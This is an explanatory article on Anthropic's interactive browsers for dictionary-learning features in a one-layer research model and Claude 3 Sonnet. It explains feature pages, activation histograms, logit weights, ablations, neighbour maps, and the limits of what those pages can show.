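# Anthropic's interactive browsers for dictionary-learning features

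## What the browsers are and why Anthropic built them

Anthropic's feature browsers are public web pages where anyone can look through the features inside a language model one at a time. A feature is a direction in the space of a model's internal activity that ideally stands for one recognisable concept or pattern, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has released two of these browsers. The first came out in October 2023 with *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) and covers a tiny model that the company trained for research. The second followed in May 2024 with *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) and covers Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial product.

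A visitor to the 2023 browser searches or sorts a list of features and picks one to open its page. The page consists mostly of snippets of real text, with an orange background behind the words that activate the feature. It also lists words that the feature makes more or less likely to come next, and underlines the places where the model's predictions get better or worse when researchers switch the feature off. Reading a page partly involves guessing what the highlighted words have in common and checking whether the guess fits the words that the feature promotes.

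### Tokens, neurons and activations

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token, it scores how likely each entry in its vocabulary is to come next, then converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities. Some of the computation that produces the logits happens in neurons, simple units that each output one number per token, called an activation. The model behind the 2023 browser has 512 neurons, so each token has a list of 512 activations, called the activation vector.

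Trying to understand such a model by checking what text activates each neuron mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Such neurons are called polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues describe one in their small model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers had already found polysemantic neurons in image models, including one in the vision network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

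One likely cause is superposition. A model can use far more features than it has neurons, so each feature is represented by its own weighted combination of neurons, and these combinations overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as the features rarely occur together. Arabic script, for instance, makes up 0.13% of the tokens on which Anthropic trained the small model, and it rarely appears in the same passage as Korean. In that model, the neuron that correlates best with Arabic text responds to a mix of non-English languages.

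Superposition isn't the only cause of polysemantic neurons, though. Brian Chen, who also built the 2023 browser, trained models in which neurons typically fired alone, and the neurons were still polysemantic. The paper explains why with a toy case. Suppose text comes in four equally common and mutually exclusive kinds, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to divide its probability among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has to choose between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training minimises loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings. This persuaded the team to stop trying to train models whose neurons each had one meaning, and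 instead to decompose the activations of ordinary models after training.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The tool for taking them apart is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vectors out of a few features at a time. In symbols, it approximates each vector x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here b is a bias that is the same for every token. Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, which in the small model is a list of 512 numbers. The number fᵢ(x) is the feature's activation, which measures how strongly the feature is present at this token. It is zero for most features at most tokens. Researchers call the full set of directions a dictionary, and they call the search for it dictionary learning.

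The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, subtracts the bias from x, multiplies the result by a table of learned weights, adds a second bias and turns any negative numbers into zeros. This gives the feature activations. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each activation by its feature's direction and adds everything up to rebuild x. Training penalises the squared difference between the rebuilt vector and the original, and also the sum of the feature activations. The second penalty keeps most features at zero. It also lets a dictionary hold many more features than there are neurons, since only a handful of features have to account for any one vector.

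No one specifies which concepts the autoencoder should learn, so a finished dictionary is a few thousand or a few million unnamed directions. Someone has to find out what they respond to.

How much features differ from neurons is still an open question. The Arabic-script feature in the 2023 model draws noticeably on 27 neurons, and no single neuron resembles it. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, repeated the experiment on another one-layer model. In a comment published with the paper, he reported that 4% of the features were each well explained by a single neuron, while 92% drew on many neurons. Templeton and colleagues compared a random subset of Claude 3 Sonnet's features with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of those features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

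More recent work weakens the older assumption that neurons are hopeless as units of study. *ADAG* (2026), a paper on describing a model's circuits automatically, traces the use of learned dictionaries to "a belief that the neuron basis is uninterpretable". It then cites a result by Arora and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), that circuits made of neurons are about as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), which studies a close relative of the sparse autoencoder called a transcoder, has the subtitle "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise". A sparse circuit has few parts, but each part could still have several meanings, so the result of Arora and colleagues leaves the neuron with four unrelated triggers as puzzling as before.

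### The 2023 browser

Anthropic chose a very small model with a single layer because it took little compute to train and made each feature's effect on the logits easy to calculate. The team trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a standard public text collection, rather than on Anthropic's internal data, so that others could reproduce the work more easily. They also trained a second model that differed only in its random starting point, to see whether the same features would appear in both.

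The researchers trained dictionaries of many sizes on these two models, from 512 features to 131,072, using about 8 billion activation vectors for each dictionary. The browser covers 90 dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues advise starting with A/1, the one they studied most, which has 4,096 features, or eight for every neuron. In a sample of 100 million dataset examples, 168 of these features were never active and another 292 were active on fewer than one example in a million, so not all of them are worth viewing.

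Every feature has a three-part name. In A/1/3450, the name of the Arabic-script feature, the letter identifies the model (A is the main one and B its twin), the first number identifies the dictionary, and the last number identifies the feature within that dictionary. The runs from A/0 to A/5 share one sparsity setting and grow from 512 features in A/0 to 4,096 in A/1, 16,384 in A/2, and 131,072 in A/5. The last number does not carry over between dictionaries. For example, A/0/45 and A/1/2357 both respond to base64, a scheme for writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. Neurons have similar names, such as A/neurons/489.

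The release has three interfaces. Most visitors will start with the pages for single features. The second interface shows 25 sample texts and, for each token, all the features active there. This helps explain gaps that look like defects on a single feature's page. For example, the Arabic feature A/1/3450 often doesn't fire on the prefix "al-", but a different Arabic feature, A/1/3134, fires in exactly those places. The third interface is a two-dimensional map of the features of A/1 and A/0 together, made with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep near neighbours close when it reduces many dimensions to two.

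Brian Chen created the interface with support from Shan Carter. It replaced a much earlier version by Trenton Bricken. Bricken and Adly Templeton built the tools that collect the data shown on the pages, and Templeton also built the tools that measure what happens when a feature is set to zero.

### The 2024 browser

A one-layer model contains very little knowledge about the world. By 2023 other researchers had used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable features in somewhat bigger models, including one with six layers, but it was still unclear whether the method would scale to large, state-of-the-art ones. Templeton and colleagues tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, in the version that Anthropic had released on March 4, 2024 and was still selling when the paper came out. This time they used the residual stream halfway through the model instead of neuron activations. The residual stream is the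 running total to which every layer adds its output. It is smaller than the neuron layers, so it takes less computation to work with, and the team expected the middle of the model to hold the more abstract features.

The result was three dictionaries, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. The paper calls them 1M, 4M and 34M and uses these labels in feature names, such as 34M/31164353 for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. On average, fewer than 300 features are active on a given token. By the end of training, about 2% of the features in the 1M dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active, as were 35% in the 4M dictionary and 65% in the 34M dictionary. That left the 34M dictionary with about 12 million working features.

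Adam Pearce and Brian Chen made this browser, and Pearce also made the accompanying interactive map of related features. The paper and the browser are more closely linked than in 2023. When the paper discusses a feature, it shows a few examples chosen from the 20 that activate the feature most strongly. Clicking the feature's number brings up a larger, randomly sampled set, so readers can check the hand-picked examples against less favorable evidence without interrupting their reading for long.

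Claude 3 Sonnet is also proprietary, which Anthropic attributes to safety and competition. For that reason, the paper omits the model's size and the units on certain plots, and it uses a simplified tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) instead of the real one. The word fragments a reader sees may therefore not exactly match those the model processes.

The example texts come from two public collections, the Pile (without its "books3" portion) and Common Crawl, rather than from Anthropic's own training data. They include none of the conversations between a human and an assistant on which Anthropic fine-tunes Claude, so, as the paper notes, they may give a poor picture of features that specialise in such conversations. The paper also describes a general feature for harmful content, active on slurs and violence among other things, but does not link to its examples because they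 are unpleasant to read.

### Why publish the features at all

Anthropic built the browsers partly because its researchers could not see how to summarise the features. Bricken and colleagues wrote that "no concise summary will capture their breadth" and told readers that browsing was the best way to get a sense of them.

The team also had no metric that could replace manual inspection. In most machine learning, a test score shows whether a method works. The team hoped for something similar and tried measuring the total information in a dictionary and its activations, on the theory that the best dictionary would need the least. But this measure did not track what they cared about, and it could favour dictionaries with hundreds of features active at once over sparser ones. They instead used a mixture of signals, with manual inspection first among them, and said they trusted no metric more than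 human judgment of whether a feature is interpretable.

If human judgment is the standard, outsiders need the material to judge by. They need it all the more because the team acknowledges that it cherry-picked the features the 2023 paper examines closely (for Arabic, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64) because they were easy to analyse. In the browser, a sceptic can sort the features of A/1 at random and examine whichever come up, and do the same for the neurons. The team also published the features of a control model whose weights it had shuffled. It found little sense in those, apart from features for single tokens, and invited readers to check.

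Browsing can also turn up things that nobody would have thought to test for. Dictionary A/1 has three features for base64. One responds more to letters and another to digits, but the third, A/1/1544, seemed to follow no rule. The researchers' first clue was that it responded strongly to the string ICAgICAg, which decodes to six spaces. They found that the feature responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text. Colleagues from elsewhere in Anthropic also searched for features at what the acknowledgements call a "Feature Party".

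A party is a workable way to explore 4,096 features, but not 34 million. At one page per second, day and night, viewing the largest Sonnet dictionary would take more than a year. Templeton and colleagues call exploring features at this scale an open problem, so their browser is more of a reference work. Readers use it by following a feature number from the paper or exploring outward from a known feature on the map.

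### Where the browsers stand in 2026

In May 2026 the 2024 paper by Templeton and colleagues appeared on the preprint server arXiv, still dated May 21, 2024. Because this version is static, it has fixed images in place of the web edition's interactive maps. The wording is unchanged, so it still includes instructions to click on a feature's number for more examples and a recommendation to use the interactive interface to explore neighbourhoods. A line at the top reads "HTML version", referring to the web edition, which readers need for the interactive parts.

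In late August 2026, the page for Bricken and colleagues on Anthropic's site still opened with entries for browsing A/1 and the full set of dictionaries. The page for Templeton and colleagues still had its references to feature pages and the map in July. Anthropic has evidently kept these entry points, but that doesn't establish that the browser pages behind them still load.

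## How a feature page and the map of neighbouring features work

A feature page shows which text activates the feature and how the feature then changes the model's predictions. The autoencoder learned only from activations, not from the predictions, so agreement between these two kinds of evidence gives some support to an interpretation of the feature. The Arabic-script feature A/1/3450, which responds to Arabic, Farsi and Urdu text, is a good first example because a computer can easily check whether a character belongs to that script.

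### Dataset examples

The snippets on the 2023 pages come from a sample of 100 million training tokens. Bricken and colleagues took only ten tokens from each passage, which spreads the sample over about ten million passages and stops a single long document from filling a page. Each snippet shows the sampled token with four tokens on either side.

A nine-token snippet may hold only four or five Arabic letters, because the tokenizer often splits a letter into two tokens (ث becomes the bytes \xd8 and \xab). The orange shading also looks patchy, because A/1/3450 typically fires only on the last token of a split letter. A different feature, A/1/3399, fires on the first token.

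Besides the strongest examples, the page shows examples that activate the feature more weakly. The researchers divided the range from zero to the feature's maximum activation into 11 equal activation intervals and sampled at random within each. Interval 0 is the strongest, and by interval 5 the activation has fallen to about half. In earlier work, the team had relied too heavily on the strongest examples. Many neurons seem to have one meaning at their strongest activations but turn out to have several at weaker ones.

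Rare features have fewer examples to display. A feature active on one token in a million has only about a hundred in the whole sample.

The random examples in the 2024 release likewise come from evenly spaced bands, which the paper calls "activation buckets". Templeton and colleagues also show images that activate some features, even though they trained the dictionaries only on text. They picked these images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, so the images, unlike the random text samples, don't guard against cherry-picking.

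### The activation histogram

A histogram shows how often the feature is active at each strength. For A/1/3450, Bricken and colleagues also coloured the bars to show how much of the text was Arabic. They did this by giving each string s a score:

log( P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) )

The score is high when a string is more likely in Arabic-script text than in text overall. By Bayes' rule, the ratio inside the logarithm equals P(Arabic script | s) / P(Arabic script), which is easier to compute. The researchers set P(Arabic script | s) to 1 if every character in s belongs to the Arabic Unicode blocks, and to one in ten billion otherwise. For tokens that are only part of a letter, they sampled real occurrences and counted how many came from Arabic script.

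Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The share rises with activation strength, from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. Even 25% is about 190 times the base rate, so a weak activation is still some evidence that a token is Arabic. But three out of four tokens with the faint orange tint that marks a weak activation are something other than Arabic. Part of the shortfall arises because the score counts punctuation shared with other scripts as non-Arabic, even in the middle of an Arabic sentence.

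These percentages don't measure how much Arabic the feature misses, so the team also correlated the feature's activation with the score over 40 million tokens. The correlation was 0.74, and misses and false alarms both lower it below 1.

Few features can be tested this cleanly, because a concept such as sarcasm doesn't correspond to a Unicode block. For Claude 3 Sonnet's more abstract features, Templeton and colleagues instead had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the highlighted text matched a description of the feature.

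### Logit weights

Behind the page's list of promoted and suppressed tokens are logit weights, which come from multiplying the feature's direction by the model's own weights:

logit weights of feature i = dᵢ · W_down · π · L · W_unembed

From left to right, the factors follow the feature's path to the output:

- dᵢ is the feature's direction, with one number for each neuron.
- W_down is the table of weights that carries the neurons' activity into the residual stream, which has 128 dimensions in this model.
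- π and L together approximate layer normalisation, a step that recentres and rescales the residual stream before the output. π subtracts the mean, and L multiplies each dimension by a fixed number.
- W_unembed converts the 128 numbers into one for every token in the vocabulary.

The only approximation is L, which is fixed, whereas real layer normalisation rescales by an amount that varies from token to token. Everything else is exact, because in a one-layer model only layer normalisation comes between the neurons and the output. In a deeper model, later layers would also respond to the feature, and this product would leave out their contribution.

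A token's logit weight times the feature's activation estimates how much the feature shifts that token's logit. If the activation is 5 and two tokens have weights of 0.4 and 0, the feature raises the first token's logit by 2 relative to the second's, which multiplies the odds of the first token against the second by e², or about 7. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the researchers shifted each feature's weights to make their median zero.

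Bricken and colleagues plotted the weights of A/1/3450 across the vocabulary and found a large hump at zero and a much smaller one far to the right. The small hump consists of Arabic characters and tokens used to write them, such as \xd8 and \xd9, which are often the first half of a split letter. So the feature both responds to Arabic script and makes more of it likely, although the autoencoder's training did not require this match.

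The large hump is probably interference. Features share neurons, so each one slightly raises or lowers the logits of thousands of unrelated tokens. A comparison with the twin model, B, supports this reading. The activations of B's Arabic feature, B/1/1334, correlate with those of A/1/3450 at 0.91, but the two features' logit weights correlate at only 0.23. The Arabic tokens stand out in both models, while the hump around zero looks close to random noise.

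In another pair, A/1/3949 and B/1/3321, both features fire mainly on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, and predict the full stop that follows. Their activations correlate at 0.98, but their logit weights correlate negatively, because the full stop is the only token that either feature strongly promotes. Readers of a list of promoted tokens should therefore look for the point where the weights drop sharply, and not try to explain the tokens below it.

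Some features lack such a clear gap. For the base64 feature A/1/2357, the weights change gradually between base64 tokens and others. The token "fr", for example, can be part of a base64 string or an abbreviation for French, so promoting it too strongly would harm predictions in other contexts.

### Ablation underlines

Logit weights can overstate a feature's importance. The weights may be too small to matter once multiplied by real activations, or the feature may fire only where other features have already made the promoted tokens very unlikely. The fixed scaling in L may also be a poor approximation. Ablation tests the effect directly by setting the feature's activation to zero on real text and measuring how the predictions change.

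The procedure starts by running a passage through the model as far as the neurons. The autoencoder then computes the feature's activation at each token, and the researchers replace each activation vector x with

x − fᵢ(x) dᵢ

before running the rest of the model. This removes only the one feature's contribution. Whatever the autoencoder failed to capture about x stays in place, so its reconstruction errors don't contaminate the comparison.

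The underlines show how removing the feature changes the probability of each token in the text. One colour marks tokens that became less likely, which means the feature was helping to predict them, and the other marks tokens that became more likely, which means the feature was lowering their probability. The paper calls the colours blue and red in one passage and purple and orange in another, so a clear example is a safer guide than the names.

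The orange background marks the token where the feature is active, and the underline marks the token being predicted. In a one-layer model, changing the neurons at one token can affect only the prediction of the next token. If the feature is active on B in the sequence A, B, C, the background appears behind B and the underline under C.

In one short Arabic passage where A/1/3450 was active on every token, ablating it made the model worse at predicting every Arabic token and better at predicting a full stop. Bricken and colleagues found the same pattern in intervals 0 and 5, with larger effects where the feature was more active. The only tokens the feature made less likely were punctuation marks shared with other scripts.

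Ablation can also explain activations that look like mistakes. The DNA feature A/1/2937 fires on the characters '- in the string 5'-TCT, even though those characters aren't DNA letters. The notation 5'- commonly introduces a DNA sequence, and ablating the feature makes the model worse at predicting the DNA that follows.

In the 2024 paper, Templeton and colleagues show ablations for a few chosen prompts. They set a feature to zero at one token position and measure how this changes the likelihood of one possible next word relative to another. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, they compare "Sacramento" with "Albany". The five features with the largest effects represent Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers.

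Someone who looked only at the shading would have missed most of these. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California feature the 97th. Across this prompt and one about a man who wants to be alone, the correlation between activation and ablation effect was only 0.12. Scaling Monosemanticity acknowledges that the Bryant example is somewhat cherry-picked and that other prompts revealed less about the intermediate steps. Still, these two examples are enough to show that a deep orange background doesn't mean a feature matters much for the next word.

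Ablating every active feature at every position takes a separate run of the model for each ablation. Attribution, an estimate that takes less compute, multiplies the feature's activation by the dot product of its direction and the gradient of the logit difference. The gradient measures how sensitive that difference is to small changes in the residual stream. On those two prompts, attributions had a correlation of about 0.81 with ablation effects. Attribution is the closest measure in the 2024 paper to a logit weight, but it applies to a single prompt, whereas a logit weight is a fixed property of the feature, so a page can list it once.

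### The most similar neuron

Bricken and colleagues tested whether the autoencoder had found A/1/3450, the Arabic script feature, by rediscovering a neuron that was already easy to interpret. They searched for neurons whose 20 strongest examples included Arabic script. They found one, and its examples were 18 in English, one in Cyrillic and one in Arabic.

Anthropic's researchers also looked for the neuron whose activations correlate most closely with the feature's. This catches cases where several neurons cancel each other out and leave one tracking the feature. They had tried picking the neuron with the largest weight in the feature's direction, but that sometimes missed a similar neuron. For A/1/3450, the three largest weights are all negative, so those neurons' activity counts against the feature.

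The neuron that best matches the Arabic feature by correlation is A/neurons/489, which responds to a mix of non-English languages. Arabic makes up only a small fraction of the text that activates it, and the tokens it promotes most include Russian and Korean ones. The same neuron is also the best match for the Hebrew feature A/1/416, with a correlation of just 0.1. In the list of neurons, Arabic and Hebrew would both fall under this one mixed entry.

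### Neighbouring features

A page describes one feature in isolation. To find related ones, the researchers compare feature directions by cosine similarity:

cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) = dᵢ · dⱼ / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖dⱼ‖)

This measure is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. A high value means that the features push the model's activity in nearly the same direction, so they should have similar effects on its predictions, but they needn't fire on the same tokens. For example, the three base64 features in A/1 have similar directions, but the encoder weights that decide when each one fires differ more, which helps distinguish the features.

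The 2023 map uses UMAP to position its 4,608 features based on their directions, each of which is a list of 512 numbers. UMAP is set to find each feature's 15 nearest neighbours by cosine similarity.

Bricken and colleagues calculated the map's clusters separately from its layout. They reduced the same features to ten dimensions and ran HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups densely packed points and can leave outlying points ungrouped. Each cluster needed at least three members. Ten dimensions preserve more of the original structure than two, so a cluster may look scattered on the map because of the flat layout. Another UMAP, in one dimension, sets the order of the accompanying list by arranging the unclustered features and one central member of each cluster. Entries near each other in the list are therefore often related, though one dimension can preserve even fewer relationships than two.

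For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues compared features from all three dictionaries at once. Features for particular places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, are close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature (34M/31164353). Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and nearby Solano County are further away. Features for tourist destinations unconnected to California, including the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye in Scotland, are further still. The autoencoder received no map or list of attractions, so the arrangement reflects how Sonnet represents these places.

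The neighbourhood around the immunology feature 1M/533737 has separate groups for weakened immune systems, specific diseases and vaccines, with features for legal and social immunity well away from the rest. Around the inner conflict feature 1M/284095, the themes blend together. Features for balancing trade-offs are near those for opposing principles, and both are some distance from features for guilt and reluctance.

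### How features split

Putting several dictionaries on one map makes feature splitting visible. A "San Francisco" feature in the 1M dictionary splits into two features in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M dictionary, all close to the original but more specific. Larger dictionaries also contain features with no obvious counterpart in smaller ones. The 4M and 34M dictionaries have a group of earthquake features in this neighbourhood, and none of the nearest 1M features seem related to that group.

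For the small model, Bricken and colleagues traced splits by comparing when features fire. For each pair of features, they measured the cosine similarity of the two features' activations on the tokens where the first was active, then on the tokens where the second was active, and kept the higher result. Keeping the higher one matters because a narrow feature fires on only a small fraction of the tokens where a broad feature fires. They linked two features if the result was above about 0.4.

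One broad feature, A/0/341, fires on "the" in mathematical writing and promotes general words such as "denominator" and "theorem". In the larger dictionary A/2, a version for machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and one for gravitation and field theory promotes "gauge" and "Lagrangian". Features can merge as well as split from one dictionary to the next, so the links between them don't form a tree.

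Comparing dictionaries of different sizes helps explain feature pages that make little sense on their own. Small dictionaries have features that seem to fire on every word beginning with the token "P", which is odd because the model could handle a single token without using its neurons. In larger dictionaries, these split into many features for "P" in particular contexts, which the small dictionary had merged.

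It is less clear whether the narrow features are separate in the model. A/4 has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. The model might instead represent "the" and the subject matter separately, with the sparsity penalty favouring one combined feature because it keeps fewer features active. Bricken and colleagues allow for this but think that at least some of the combinations are real. If the model represented "the" and physics separately, it could only add a boost for words that follow "the" to a boost for physics words. A dedicated feature can more sharply favour the nouns that follow "the" in physics, which training rewards. This argument explains why the model might have such features, but it doesn't establish how many of the hundred-odd are real.

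### Why a flat map distorts distances

No flat map can preserve all the distances between features. In 512 dimensions, 512 directions can all be at right angles to one another and so equally far apart, but on a plane at most three points can be. UMAP therefore has to distort some distances, and it gives priority to keeping near neighbours close together.

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, warn that a UMAP map can place similar features far apart and dissimilar ones close together. They give an example from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, in which two features related to music albums are each other's nearest neighbours in the original space but not on the map. They didn't measure how often this happens or test Anthropic's maps.

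To address this, they show a second view next to the UMAP. It covers the original high-dimensional points with overlapping balls, draws each ball as a dot, and connects two dots if their balls share a feature. The connections therefore don't depend on positions on the screen. On Anthropic's maps, closeness is best used as a guide to which pages to open next, and the width of a gap, such as the one around legal immunity, is best not treated as a measurement. The cosine similarity of two features' directions measures how close they actually are.

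### What each release includes

Both releases are built around dataset examples and a map. Bricken and colleagues also show the effects of every feature in the browser with logit weights and ablations. Templeton and colleagues do not describe a logit, ablation or neuron panel on the 2024 feature pages, but they report related analyses in the paper for selected features and prompts.

| Part | 2023 | 2024 |
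|---|---|---|
| Strongest text examples | Yes | Yes |
| Random examples from activation intervals | Yes | Yes |
| Image examples | No | Hand-picked, in the paper |
| Activation histogram | Yes; the paper colours four by content | In the paper, for four simple features |
| Logit weights | Every feature | Not described in the paper |
| Ablation effects | Every feature | In the paper, for chosen prompts |
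| Comparison with neurons | In the paper; neurons also have their own pages | In the paper, for a random subset of features |
| Map of neighbours | A/0 and A/1 together | Neighbourhoods across 1M, 4M and 34M |

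## What a reader can and cannot conclude from a feature page

A name that fits the strongest examples on a feature page may not describe how the model uses the feature. Researchers have tested several steps in the reasoning from those examples to the feature's use. Some steps hold up well for strong activations but badly for weak ones, and others need evidence that text examples can't provide.

### "The top examples show what the feature means"

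Bricken and colleagues checked whether their interpretations also held for weaker activations. In a blinded test, co-author Adam Jermyn scored a random set of features and neurons. He formed an interpretation of each from its promoted tokens and from examples at every activation strength, then judged separate activation intervals against it. The rubric gave up to 3 points for confidence in the interpretation, 5 for how well the highlighted tokens fitted it, 3 for how well the promoted tokens did, and 3 for how specific it was, for a maximum of 14.

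Jermyn scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neuron intervals. A 0 meant that Jermyn couldn't guess what the neuron represented. Intervals with stronger activations fitted the interpretations better than those with weaker ones. The gap between features and neurons is too wide to be explained by one person scoring generously. But Jermyn was the only annotator and had helped write the rubric, so the median of 12 is a rough measure.

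The scoring also gave every interval equal weight, regardless of how many activations it contained. The same issue affects the browser's random examples and was the subject of a dispute over the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and of three others with straightforward meanings, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant to the description) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations all matched well. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique by a researcher whose team had trained similar autoencoders, points out that Opus's rating at the feature's median activation was "irrelevant". Judging by eye from the graph of ratings, the researcher estimated that fewer than 10% of activations were strong enough to justify the label "Golden Gate Bridge".

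A feature page could hide this. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens, with a maximum activation of 10, and the page shows five random examples from each of five equally wide activation bands.

| Activation (invented) | Tokens | About the bridge | About the bridge, of 5 shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 6 to 8 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| 4 to 6 | 50 | 40 | 4 |
| 2 to 4 | 120 | 48 | 2 |
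| 0 to 2 | 800 | 0 | 0 |

On the page, 16 of the 25 examples (64%) are about the bridge, compared with 118 in 1,000 (12%) of all the activations. If the page instead ranked the activations and sampled from each tenth, eight of the ten groups would come entirely from the weakest band. The critic also suggests a simpler fix, printing the percentage of activations in each interval next to it.

Anthropic replies that strong activations matter most because they affect the model most. In the one-layer model, this follows almost directly from how logit weights work. For larger models, Bricken and colleagues admit that the case rests on conjecture and heuristic arguments. Templeton and colleagues add that rounding weak activations to zero can make features more specific without making the autoencoder's reconstruction much worse.

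A commenter on the critique proposed a compromise: weight each activation by its strength. Weighting each token in the table by the midpoint of its band raises the share about the bridge from 12% to 35%. A plot weighted this way showed that most of the Arabic-script feature's total activation came from Arabic text. Nobody has published the equivalent plot for the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

How much weak activations matter depends on how the feature is used. Turning a feature up to change the model's behaviour relies on strong activations, which fit the feature's name. But as the critic points out, an alarm that shuts a model down whenever its "code error" feature fires would go off constantly, because the feature also fires weakly on other things. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss some real errors.

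### "The description is right"

Anthropic had too many features to describe by hand, so it used automated interpretability. In 2023, it gave Claude 2 up to 49 examples for a feature, along with some of the feature's promoted and suppressed tokens, and had it write a short explanation. In a fresh conversation, Claude then used the explanation to predict the feature's activation on every token in 60 unseen snippets. Its predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons.

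Claude also predicted whether particular tokens were likely to come next when the feature was active. Half of the tokens were random, and half ranked roughly 10th to 60th in the feature's list of promoted tokens. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing. Claude had seen the ten most promoted tokens while writing the explanation, so it could have done well partly by spotting similar ones. Even so, the test shows that the explanations contain some information about how a feature affects the output.

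Explanations score higher on the activation test than they would on ordinary text. Half of the test's snippets came from places where the feature was active, whereas a typical feature fires on between one token in a thousand and one in a million. When Bricken and colleagues reweighted the results to reflect these frequencies, many features' scores fell close to zero. When a feature fires this rarely, a description that wrongly predicts activity even occasionally produces more false alarms than hits. The reweighted test is also flawed because it rewards descriptions that almost always predict zero.

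A description can also fail in two ways. The feature may fire on text that doesn't match the description, which is a failure of specificity, or fail to fire on text that does, which is a failure of sensitivity. EleutherAI, a research group that builds tools for automated interpretability, treats a description as a classifier that predicts where the feature is active. A good description matches most of the text that activates the feature and little other text.

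The ratings by Claude 3 Opus measure only specificity, which is easier to measure than sensitivity because a computer can list the places where a feature fired and a rater can check them. Measuring sensitivity requires a fair sample of all the text about a concept, including passages that never name it. Templeton and colleagues couldn't find an unbiased way to generate such a sample at scale. They also suspected that many features are narrower than their descriptions. If so, a feature's failure to fire on text that matches its description might mean only that the description is too broad.

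*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports a small test of the Golden Gate Bridge feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, with any English in parentheses removed. On every sentence, the feature had a higher average activation than any other feature. This is good evidence that the feature isn't tied to English, but encyclopedia openings are about the easiest text to test it on.

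Checking whether a feature matches its concept is difficult even when a computer can recognise the concept. For the 2023 model, the correlation between a feature's activation and an automatic test for its concept was 0.8 for DNA, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64. Bricken and colleagues attribute the low base64 figure mostly to the test, which also counts hexadecimal strings, although the model has a separate feature for those.

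Outside Anthropic, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, scored automatic descriptions of every feature in two dictionaries from Pythia 160M, a small open model. Each dictionary had 32,768 features. A language model used each description to distinguish 100 sequences that activated the feature from 100 that didn't. The average score was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a quarter of descriptions below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8. If the inactive sequences are ordinary text, they are a weak test of overly broad descriptions. For a feature that responds to just one bridge, the description "mentions of bridges" would still correctly rule out almost all the inactive sequences, because few of them would mention any bridge.

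### "The model uses this feature"

Text examples can't establish that a feature has a function in the model because, as Templeton and colleagues note, a feature could respond reliably to something and still have no function. The 2023 pages include ablations, which give direct evidence of a feature's effect. For Claude 3 Sonnet, that evidence comes mainly from experiments in the paper.

The most striking experiments use steering, which holds a feature at a chosen value while the model runs. The researchers split the residual stream into the part that the autoencoder can rebuild and the remaining error. At every token, they changed one feature in the rebuilt part, added the error back unchanged, and ran the later layers on the result. Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when they held the bridge feature at 10 times its maximum. Turning up the code-error feature made the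 model produce a false error message for working code. Holding that feature at a negative value made it predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

The researchers had named these features from the text that activated them, and steering then produced related behaviour on prompts where the features weren't active. That would be unlikely if the names were badly wrong for strong activations. But 10 times the maximum is far outside a feature's normal range. Interesting results usually required values beyond those observed, perhaps because related features normally rise together and steering changes only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the output typically became nonsense, such as one token repeated forever. Steering therefore shows what a direction can make the model do, which may differ from what the model does in ordinary use. When the researchers held a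 feature for hatred and slurs at 20 times its maximum, Sonnet produced racist abuse, but they stressed that this didn't mean it would do so normally.

To test whether other sensible directions would work as well as features, the team took seven cases where steering with a feature had succeeded and built an alternative direction for each from one or two positive and negative examples. The alternatives worked about as well in two cases and failed in five. This result favours the features, but the team had picked cases where they were already known to work, and alternatives built from more examples might have done better.

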